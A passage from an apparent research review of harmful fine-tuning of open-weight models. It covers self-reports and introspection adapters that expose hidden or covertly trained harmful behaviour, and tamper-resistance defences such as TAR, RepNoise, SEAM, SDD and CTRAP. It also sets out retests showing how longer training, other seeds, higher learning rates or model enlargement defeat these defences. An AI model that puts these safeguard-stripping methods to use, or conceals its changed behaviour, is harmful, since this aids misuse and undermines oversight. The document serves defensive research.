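A provider that can't test every context might ask the fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed. The evidence that this would work is mixed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had misaligned them, and as less harmful once further training had realigned them. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that for some training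 subjects, models' self-reports didn't match their behavior.

Researchers have tried to make such reports more reliable through training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit such as playing down fire risks. They trained one small LoRA adapter that made any of these versions describe its habit when attached to it. They hoped the adapter would also work on versions with habits that were not in its training.

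The adapter exposed hidden behaviour to a fair extent. An auditing agent that used it identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its investigations of 56 test models trained not to confess, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The team also made nine models that had covertly learned to comply with harmful requests while behaving normally in ordinary conversation. The adapter revealed the compliance at least once in seven of the nine, and in 57.8% of attempts overall.

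These success rates are generous, because the method was allowed ten guesses per model in the first test and five in the second, and only one had to be right. Shenoy and colleagues also acknowledge a high rate of false reports. When the adapter was attached to a model that had none of the habits it was trained to describe, the model's answers still tended to describe one. This is a serious weakness for screening, because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers.

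In August 2026, Yoshida and colleagues studied a harder problem, side effects that nobody had deliberately trained. They asked their public fine-tunes whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in each category of harm. Without special training, the models got the direction right in only 13% to 32% of cases, depending on the test, while random guessing would score 33%. The answer format may explain part of this failure, because the scoring program accepted only answers containing exactly one of five set phrases.

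Trained adapters did better, especially on familiar categories. When both the model and the category were new, the best adapter got the direction right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always answering "unchanged" would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A simple classifier that used the models' activations was often about as accurate, but unlike the adapters, it couldn't describe what had changed. The adapters' descriptions were clearly better than those of untrained models.

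A provider could test the model on whatever such a description mentions, but can't treat a model's report that nothing changed as reassurance.

### When side effects give an attack away

A fine-tuning provider has the best chance of catching an attacker, because it holds the training data and can see which contexts to test. Egler and colleagues measured how much testing in those contexts helps. With access to the training data, both models and a standard set of harmful questions, their auditor caught 35.6% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. When it could also put those questions in the context that the training data suggested, it caught 47.7%. With a threshold strict enough to produce no false alarms, it caught 1.9% without the context and 45.3% with it.

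Someone who finds an altered model in a public model library usually has the weights but not the training data, so they have to guess what to test. Comparing the model with the original can reveal changes in its refusals or style, but many benign fine-tunes would cause the same changes.

Side effects are therefore weak evidence of malice, and finding none is even weaker evidence of innocence. They may expose a careless attacker whose model misbehaves in ordinary conversation, and a provider can use them to choose which fine-tuning jobs to examine more closely. The provider would learn more by testing whether the model now helps with dangerous requests that the original refused, or does better at dangerous tasks. The results still need careful interpretation, because a model fine-tuned for legitimate security work may also have become better at attacks.

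Research on conditional misalignment may also overstate how much an inspector would find, because nearly all of it uses models trained on bad advice, flawed code or false answers. If training on accurate material changes a model's character less, an inspector who looks for a hostile persona could search every context and find nothing wrong.

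## Defences that block harmful training or make it ruin the model

Harmful fine-tuning often has side effects, but they rarely make a model much less useful to an attacker who works in private. Researchers have therefore tried to build stronger obstacles into open-weight models before release. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen such defences. Each is designed to keep an attacker from getting a model that is both harmful and capable. Anchoring defences are meant to stop the model from becoming harmful. Self-destructing defences let the model learn from harmful examples but are meant to make its general ability collapse in the process.

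Two losses can describe both strategies. The harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, measures how badly the model predicts answers that fulfil harmful requests, and an attacker's training lowers it. The capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks. Anchoring is designed to keep $\mathcal{L}_h$ high throughout an attack, while self-destruction is designed to make $\mathcal{L}_c$ rise as $\mathcal{L}_h$ falls.

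Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defences use only four kinds of training objective, which they call loss templates.

| Strategy | Loss template | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stability under small changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Anchoring | Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Anchoring | Training against a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, KT-IPA |
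| Self-destruction | Training against a simulated attack | CTRAP |
| Self-destruction | Linking harmful learning to lost ability | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. Some of the other placements are debatable. AntiDote, for example, trains against weight changes that a second network generates, which is also a kind of simulated attack. *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, introduced MLAC, but MLAC counts as anchoring here because it is designed to keep the harmful loss high.

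### Refusals that survive small changes

If refusals survived every small change to a model's weights, a short attack would fail. Defences of this kind look for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

δ is a change to the model, and Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for. The alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging change in Δ, so the model has to behave well even after that change. The first term, weighted by λ, further protects general ability.

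Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on harmful prompts. Vaccine imitates this shift during safety training by disturbing the activations, rather than the weights, at every layer in a damaging direction, so the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. T-Vaccine does the same but concentrates on the layers that harmful training affects most.

Harmful training removes some refusals sooner than others, and VAA tries to account for this. The developer first runs a trial attack and sorts the safety examples into those the model forgot and those it kept. During the actual safety training, VAA makes small changes to the weights and emphasises whichever group the model is currently handling worse. This should prevent a good average from hiding a few refusals that are easy to remove.

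None of these methods removes dangerous knowledge from the model. They protect it only against changes in Δ, and an attacker who holds the weights can make changes outside Δ. A larger Δ would cover longer attacks but would probably reduce ordinary performance more, because fewer settings of the weights would both resist those attacks and perform well on ordinary tasks. If the protection fails, the attacker gets a model whose general ability is intact.

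### Removing harmful information

Ordinary safety training seems to suppress a model's harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why those abilities return so quickly. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more safety training would help. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse another 10,000 unsafe questions and then attacked it. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to about 0.75 after every attack, no better than the unprotected model's score after a strong attack.

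Their own defence, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that harmful answers depend on. Filtering the pretraining data would keep such information out from the start, whereas RepNoise works on a finished model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_h$$

The first term is the prediction loss on harmless text, which preserves ordinary ability. The second measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The third is subtracted, which rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms.

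The noise term is there because a model can predict harmful answers badly while its activations still carry everything needed to produce them. An attacker's training could then quickly reconnect that information to the output. Let X be the harmful text that goes into the model, Z the activations it causes and Y the model's output. A standard result in information theory gives

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

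where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The output can't carry more information about the text than the activations do. If the activations are pure noise, later layers have nothing to work with. RepNoise only approximates this, by pushing the activations toward noise at each layer.

Rosati and colleagues attacked a model protected by RepNoise with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Its harmfulness score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 for the unprotected model. A version without the noise term scored 0.26 after the weakest attack but 0.77 after the strongest, so most of the resistance came from the noise term. They also report that RepNoise didn't reduce the model's general ability and that the model could still learn harmless tasks.

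The attacks and the defence both used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues say that RepNoise can protect against kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. They also tried to use it to keep models from writing malicious code, but the method requires models that already refuse such requests, and these didn't. This would be a problem for many cyber skills. The original gpt-oss, for instance, never refused on OpenAI's cyber tests.

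### Training against a simulated attack

A developer can also rehearse the attack during safety training and correct the model according to the result. The objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

where D_h is a set of harmful examples, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack with those examples, and R is a penalty for whatever the developer doesn't want to see at that point.

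Booster simulates a single training step. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If g is the gradient of the harmful loss and the simulated step has length α, Booster penalises the attacker's progress:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx \alpha \lVert g \rVert$$

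A small training step reduces the harmful loss by roughly the step's length times the steepness of the loss. Booster therefore moves the model to a place where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so the attacker's first steps achieve little. The penalty doesn't control how far the flat area extends.

TAR rehearses a much longer attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an ordinary safeguard that scrambles its activations on hazardous text. In biosecurity, this lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but attacks brought the score back up to 61.6%. The team then ran 750 rounds of TAR to make the safeguard harder to remove. In biosecurity, one round goes as follows:

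1. The inner loop attacks a copy of the current model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. In most cases the training text is biology that stands in for hazardous material, and in some it starts out harmless.
2. At several points during the attack, TAR tests the copy on biology text that the attack didn't use. It measures the entropy of the copy's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

   where $p_i$ is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest when the copy considers every possible next token equally likely, so high entropy means that the attack has taught it nothing useful.

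3. TAR calculates which weight changes would have made the entropy higher at those points. It adds them up as a gradient, $g_{\text{TR}}$, and discards the copy.
4. On ordinary text, it calculates a second gradient, $g_{\text{retain}}$, for keeping the model's predictions accurate and its activations close to their earlier values.
5. The outer loop applies both gradients to the weights from before the attack:

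$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. The next round attacks the updated model.

Step 5 uses an approximation: TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the attacked copy's gradient directly to the original. An exact calculation would trace how each starting weight affects the result of all 64 attack steps, which takes too much computation for a model of this size.

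Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss, as MLAC does. The model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When they maximised entropy instead, the attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the simulation.

The team tested the finished models with 24 to 26 different attacks per subject, each lasting 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests. The hazardous-knowledge test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to what weapons or cyberattacks require. The general test is MMLU without the related subjects.

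| Subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General, original | General, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR held up much better than the other methods the team tried, the best of which let the biosecurity score return to 61.3%. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7.5 to 12.6 points before any attack. The 2023 attacks that stripped refusals lowered average benchmark scores by about a point at most, a much smaller loss than the one TAR imposes on ordinary users. In the biosecurity tests, a gentler setting kept the general knowledge score at 62.5%, but attacks then raised the hazardous knowledge score to 39.9%.

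The version of TAR that protects refusals was less successful. After five attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9% of the time, a small improvement on 72.5% for the original model. The defence also made the model much worse before any attack. The prompts worked 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

TAR also depends on how well the developer anticipates the attack. One type of attack had broken earlier versions of the method. This attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7% when the team left it out of the simulations, but only to 29.7% when they included it. Resistance was consistent for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it varied with the order of the training examples.

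When TAR did resist an attack, the model's general ability afterwards was also low. So although TAR counts as anchoring, it has some of the effects of a self-destructing defence. An honest company whose training data happened to include restricted material could also end up with a damaged model. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics text, however, raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and restored little hazardous knowledge.

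### How learning harm can destroy ability

Self-destructing defences try to produce that damage deliberately. An invented model with only two weights, x and y, shows how this is possible. Suppose that both weights lie between 0 and 1, and that

$$\mathcal{L}_h = (1 - x)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = 1 + xy$$

The harmful loss depends only on x, so harmful training raises x toward 1 and does not change y. A developer could release the model with x = 0 and either y = 0 or y = 1. Both versions have a harmful loss of 1 and a capability loss of 1, so a user would see no difference between them. The table shows what happens when an attacker trains each version with a learning rate of 0.1.

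| Stage of the attack | x | Harmful loss | Capability loss, y = 0 | Capability loss, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.2 |
| After two steps | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.36 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With y = 0, the attacker gets a harmful model without raising the capability loss. With y = 1, every step that lowers the harmful loss raises the capability loss. At release, the gradient of the harmful loss is (−2, 0) and the gradient of the capability loss is (1, 0), which points in the opposite direction.

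In the toy example, an attacker could remove the trap by training on ordinary tasks at the same time, which would push y back toward 0. A real defence has to make this difficult.

### SEAM

SEAM looks for weights that behave like y = 1 in the toy. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, calculate one gradient from harmful examples, $g_a$, and another from ordinary instructions, $g_b$. They then train the model to minimise

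$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The cosine is −1 when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so minimising it makes harmful training damage the model. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage in the process. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms.

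Minimising the cosine exactly would require a second derivative for every pair of weights, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. SEAM instead estimates their combined effect by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples, increasing the learning rate tenfold from the weakest attack to the strongest. They repeated each attack 20 times. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 100, and ability was the average percentage score on four standard tests. Before the attacks, the original model scored 51.6% for ability and the SEAM model scored 50.8%.

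| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, original | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

Weak attacks left the SEAM model with most of its ability, and it still refused harmful requests. Strong attacks reduced it to producing strings of short words and punctuation. The cosine term is essential to this collapse. When the team made the term's weight a hundred times smaller, the second-strongest attack produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3%, which is the combination an attacker wants.

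Unlike in the toy example, adding ordinary training data to the attack didn't get around the defence. Wang and colleagues tried various proportions, and harmfulness stayed below 10. In some of these tests the model also kept nearly all its ability, so the attack failed without ruining the model.

SEAM was less reliable on other models. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30%, which is a low bar for a useful model. By that standard, one attack succeeded on Llama 3.2 3B, with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4%, and another succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B (12.6 and 35.5%). A weak attack on Llama 2 also succeeded, using kinds of harm that the team had left out of SEAM's training (11.7 and 49.7%). SEAM still prevented most of the harm in the Llama 3 models, since the original versions reached a harmfulness of about 78 under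 the same attacks.

SEAM also weakened newer models more. Llama 3.1 8B's ability fell from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack, compared with a drop of less than a point in Llama 2. Harmless fine-tuning of the protected Llama 2 worked about as well as fine-tuning the original, including on medical and legal questions. Training on 2,000 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous didn't ruin the model, and its ability rose slightly.

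### SDD

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts from 14 categories, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. For instance, a request for help with cyberbullying might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A filter removes any pair whose answer is too close in meaning to the prompt, because such an answer might accidentally help with the request.

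When an attacker trains this model to give harmful answers to a prompt, its existing answers to that prompt become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Chen and colleagues argue that because the existing answers are fluent and informative, suppressing them damages the model's ability to write such answers at all.

This argument is incomplete, because making the biography a less likely reply to a question about cyberbullying needn't make it a less likely reply to a question about J.K. Rowling. The team's proof shows only that harmful training lowers general ability under certain conditions in a simplified model, so the case for SDD depends on the experiments.

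In those experiments, SDD did well on the main measure, the share of answers that received the worst harmfulness rating. After attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, that share was zero for the protected Llama 2 7B Chat and 50% to 80% for the original. The result was weaker for the base model, where the share was 15% to 21% with SDD and 43% to 57% without it. The protected chat model's answers still weren't all harmless. Even before any attack, their average rating was 2.14 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), compared with 1.06 for the original.

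The protected chat model scored 47.0% on MMLU, slightly more than the original. Harmless training raised its score to 49.1%, while harmful training reduced it to 29.3%. SDD probably caused most of the drop, though perhaps not all, since Wang and colleagues' attacks on an unprotected Llama 2 lowered average ability by only about two points. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the same harmful training affected the original model's score.

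An odd drawback of SDD is that ordinary users who ask a harmful question get an irrelevant answer instead of the refusal they would expect. Chen and colleagues made another version that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant answer, and it resisted attacks about as well as the original.

### CTRAP

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training, as Booster does, but trains the resulting model to be useless. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, minimise

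$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\ D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training on the data set D_align. Inside the brackets, the model takes one gradient (∇) step of size α toward giving the harmful answers in D_harm. The collapse loss, $\ell_{\text{collapse}}$, is low if the model then predicts the word "error" at every point in ordinary conversations, D_general. The released model works normally, but its weights are close to ones at which it can say only "error".

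Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services, where the attacker supplies the data and the provider runs the training. They attacked Gemma 2 9B with 100 to 500 harmful examples. After training on 500, a model with only ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a model with CTRAP. CTRAP's rate had been only 2.5% at 300 examples, so its protection had started to weaken by the end of the tested range.

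On average, models with CTRAP learned three harmless tasks about as well as models without it. The safety training took 2.8 times as long, but the developer has to do it only once.

The low harmfulness scores are good evidence that CTRAP blocked these attacks, but weaker evidence that it did so by destroying the model. Yi and colleagues show an attacked model answering a question with a few words followed by "error" repeated hundreds of times, but their main results measure harmfulness, not lost ability. They also report that the collapse loss rose during harmful training, although by their formula it should fall as the model collapses.

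### What a collapse costs the attacker

A collapsed model is very hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, and its ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. But an attacker has no reason to repair it, because they can start again from the downloaded original and lose only one training run. The defence therefore works only if every setting the attacker is likely to try produces a harmless or useless model.

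The developers' own tests cover a small part of that range. CTRAP's attacks used up to 500 examples, SEAM's used up to 10,000, and TAR's standard attacks stopped after 500 steps. SDD's most detailed results cover attacks with up to 100 examples, although Chen and colleagues report that the defence also held up against much larger ones. By comparison, the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment had a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Independent researchers have since tested several of these defences with longer attacks. Wang and colleagues found that a known method for removing refusals without harmful training worked almost as well on the SEAM model as on the original.

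The defences also differ in what they protect against. RepNoise, SEAM, SDD and CTRAP were trained on general collections of harmful questions and answers, on subjects such as animal abuse and violent crime. Only TAR's developers measured whether an attacker could recover expert knowledge relevant to weapons, and they used multiple-choice questions. None of the five teams tested its defence against reinforcement learning meant to teach a difficult skill, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

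The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight high-end graphics processors to apply TAR to a model with 8 billion parameters, and they say larger models would need a more efficient method.

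## How long tamper resistance lasts

Independent researchers have tested many of these defences with other training settings, other kinds of tampering and longer runs, and most failed. These failures matter to an attacker working in private mainly if the model was still useful afterwards.

### The first independent retests

Qi, Wei and colleagues gave the first clear warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, on protected models that the developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could resist.

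The original tests of RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi's team shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 given the same attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to withstand their rigorous testing. They reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third restored the biosecurity score to only about 45%. When Qi's team ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model's score. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can discard failed runs.

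TAR also seems to have resisted attacks partly because fine-tuning was unstable. The first few steps of an attack produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the weights before the model could relearn anything. Attacks that avoided this instability restored the hazardous knowledge much more consistently.

Rosati and colleagues had already noticed that their method, RepNoise, was fragile. They reported in an appendix that the defence lasted for three passes through the attack data with one random seed but failed in a single pass with another, at the same learning rate. They left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the results varied so much.

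Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text it was meant to retain also restored much of its hazardous knowledge. Since the training data in both cases was unrelated to the harmful information, that information had evidently stayed in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests of TAR had missed. The protected model scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It often replied with gibberish to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with harmful requests on general subjects more often, perhaps because the training for TAR had weakened its ordinary refusals.

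### Many models and many kinds of tampering

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, extends this kind of testing to 21 models, using nine kinds of tampering. It scores the results with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for a harmful request. Each kind of deliberately harmful fine-tuning brought the average score across models to between 0.76 and 0.84, without lowering general ability by more than a tenth. Larger models were no safer. After one such attack, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

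Five of the 21 models were protected versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by the defences' developers. The worst attack on the unprotected model reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.88. The worst attack on the version protected by CRL, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests, reached 0.87. For the TAR version the figure was 0.76, but before any attack that model answered only about 18% of the general ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. StrongREJECT gives useful answers higher scores, so the TAR version may have scored lower partly because it was less capable in general.

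Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves, on three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune made little difference. On both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's.

SDD is meant to make harmful training ruin the model it protects. The search found settings that made a protected model harmful while preserving at least nine-tenths of its general ability, so an attacker who searched in the same way could avoid most of the damage.

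Before anyone attacked the two Llama models, T-Vaccine and a method called CTRL had already cut their general ability from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would score. Malicious attacks still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. A model in that state can probably write harmful answers that sound convincing, but an attacker would be unwise to rely on them.

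These seven defences used the default settings from their original papers, which may not suit newer models. To check, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. With Booster, for example, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But after a full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

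### What happened when training continued

Attackers don't need to search for better settings if they can train for longer instead. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by keeping the attack the same and measuring its effects as training went on.

The researchers tested six defences. Four were anchoring defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to forget harmful answers in a way that small weight changes shouldn't undo. The other two, CTRAP and SDD, were self-destructing defences. They applied each defence to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then attacked each protected model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the unprotected models the same way.

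Each run took 3,375 training steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 checkpoints, the team used StrongREJECT to score answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, but the smallest rise was only 0.022 and the largest was 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the unprotected model, which means many of the defences didn't delay the attack for long.

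Protection made especially little difference for Llama 3.1. At the highest learning rate, its six protected versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unprotected version finished at 0.528. The six included both self-destructing defences, so neither stopped the model from producing answers that the judge considered useful for harm.

### Where the attacker lost something

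Results for the other models varied more. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

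On Llama 2 defended with Vaccine, the attack made the model harmful without any measurable loss of capability. The model's capability score rose, possibly because the attack undid some of the damage the defence had caused.

CTRAP is designed to make harmful training destroy the model, but on Zephyr the attack reduced capability by only about an eighth. The model's harmfulness score was still one of the highest that the team reports for a protected model.

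The clearest case of an attack ruining a model involved Qwen3 defended with VAA. Capability fell at all three learning rates as harmfulness rose, and at the highest rate it ended at about the level of guessing. An attacker could stop earlier and keep more of the capability, but the model never became as harmful as the attacked versions of Llama 3.1. VAA is an anchoring defence, so it wasn't designed to cause this damage, and developers can't count on the same thing happening in other models.

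VAA on Zephyr is the best result for the defenders, because harmfulness stayed low at every checkpoint and every learning rate. But the protected model's capability score was 0.425 before any attack, more than a third below the original Zephyr's 0.664. Ordinary users would bear that loss as well as the developer, while an attacker could choose a different open model.

In this study, forced damage was a serious obstacle in some runs, but neither self-destructing defence produced it reliably. The evidence is weaker for any single combination of defence and model, because the team ran each attack with only one random seed. They also used the same capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. All the attacks used general harmful questions and answers, so the results are better evidence about restoring a model's willingness to help than about teaching it a difficult skill.

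Neither Zloczower's team nor Hossain's tested SEAM, whose developers reported the most severe collapses. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM can also fail against attacks that need no training.

### The disadvantage of moving first

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these failures occur because the developer commits to a defence first and the attacker then responds to the released model.

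Let A be the set of attacks that an attacker can afford. After an attack a, let H(a) be the model's harmfulness and C(a) its capability. If the attacker needs harmfulness of at least h and capability of at least c, the defence works only if

$$\text{for every } a \in A:\quad H(a) < h \ \text{ or }\ C(a) < c$$

The attacker needs only one exception, and every extra random seed, learning rate or checkpoint is another chance to find one. The set A also grows after release, as computing becomes cheaper and researchers publish better methods, but the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

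The developer can also train for longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, proposes simulating larger attacks. Zloczower and colleagues answer that the attacker can always choose a larger budget than the one the developer prepared for.

Their answer shows that the developer can't limit the attacker's budget, but not that a larger budget always works or that anyone could obtain a large enough one. In encryption, too, the defender moves first by choosing a key, and the attacker then has unlimited time to guess it. Encryption remains secure because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a little more work for the defender creates an enormous amount for the attacker. The case against tamper resistance therefore depends on how quickly the attacker's work increases as the defence gets stronger.

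For one broad class of defences, they rise slowly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied defences that work by slowing down training. (Their lead author also led the work on RepNoise.) They start from a standard result about how large each training step can be. If L measures how sharply the loss curves, a safe learning rate is about

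$$\eta = \frac{1}{L}$$

A larger L forces the attacker to take smaller steps, because larger ones make training unstable and ruin the model. If L is large enough, the steps are so small that they are lost to rounding.

The team's defence, SpecDef, uses this principle. It multiplies parts of some weight matrices by a large number M and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. The model's normal performance changed by at most about a point on the team's benchmarks. With a large enough M, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked Llama 3.1 8B within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried, which is close to what the designers of self-destructing defences want.

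But the same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo the protection by making the model larger. With k times as many layers, the attacker can reduce the largest multiplier from M to

$$M^{1/k}$$

Suppose that training works normally once the multiplier is down to 10. The attacker then needs four times as many layers if the developer chose M = 10,000, and six times as many if the developer chose a million. Making M a hundred times larger therefore increases the size of the attacker's model by only half, whereas in encryption a small increase in the defender's effort greatly increases the attacker's.

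The proof covers defences that work by controlling the speed of training, under some technical assumptions about the network. It doesn't rule out other kinds of defence, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look for them. Their test of the attack on Llama 3.1 covered only one protected layer because they lacked the computing power for more.

### Whether higher costs deter attackers

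A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too burdensome for some people. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the most tamper resistance can realistically achieve, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

So far, overcoming tamper resistance isn't very burdensome. Developers often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues say that when other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. They estimate that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

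Rosati and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps needed to raise Llama 3.1 8B's score on the hazardous biology test above 60%. At four of the five learning rates, the unprotected model needed an average of 10 to 30 steps, the RepNoise version 30 to 40, and the TAR version 66 to 126. At the lowest learning rate, neither protected version reached 60% within 510 steps, but an attacker could choose a higher rate. By this measure, TAR multiplied the training required by roughly three to seven, but the attack still took very little training.

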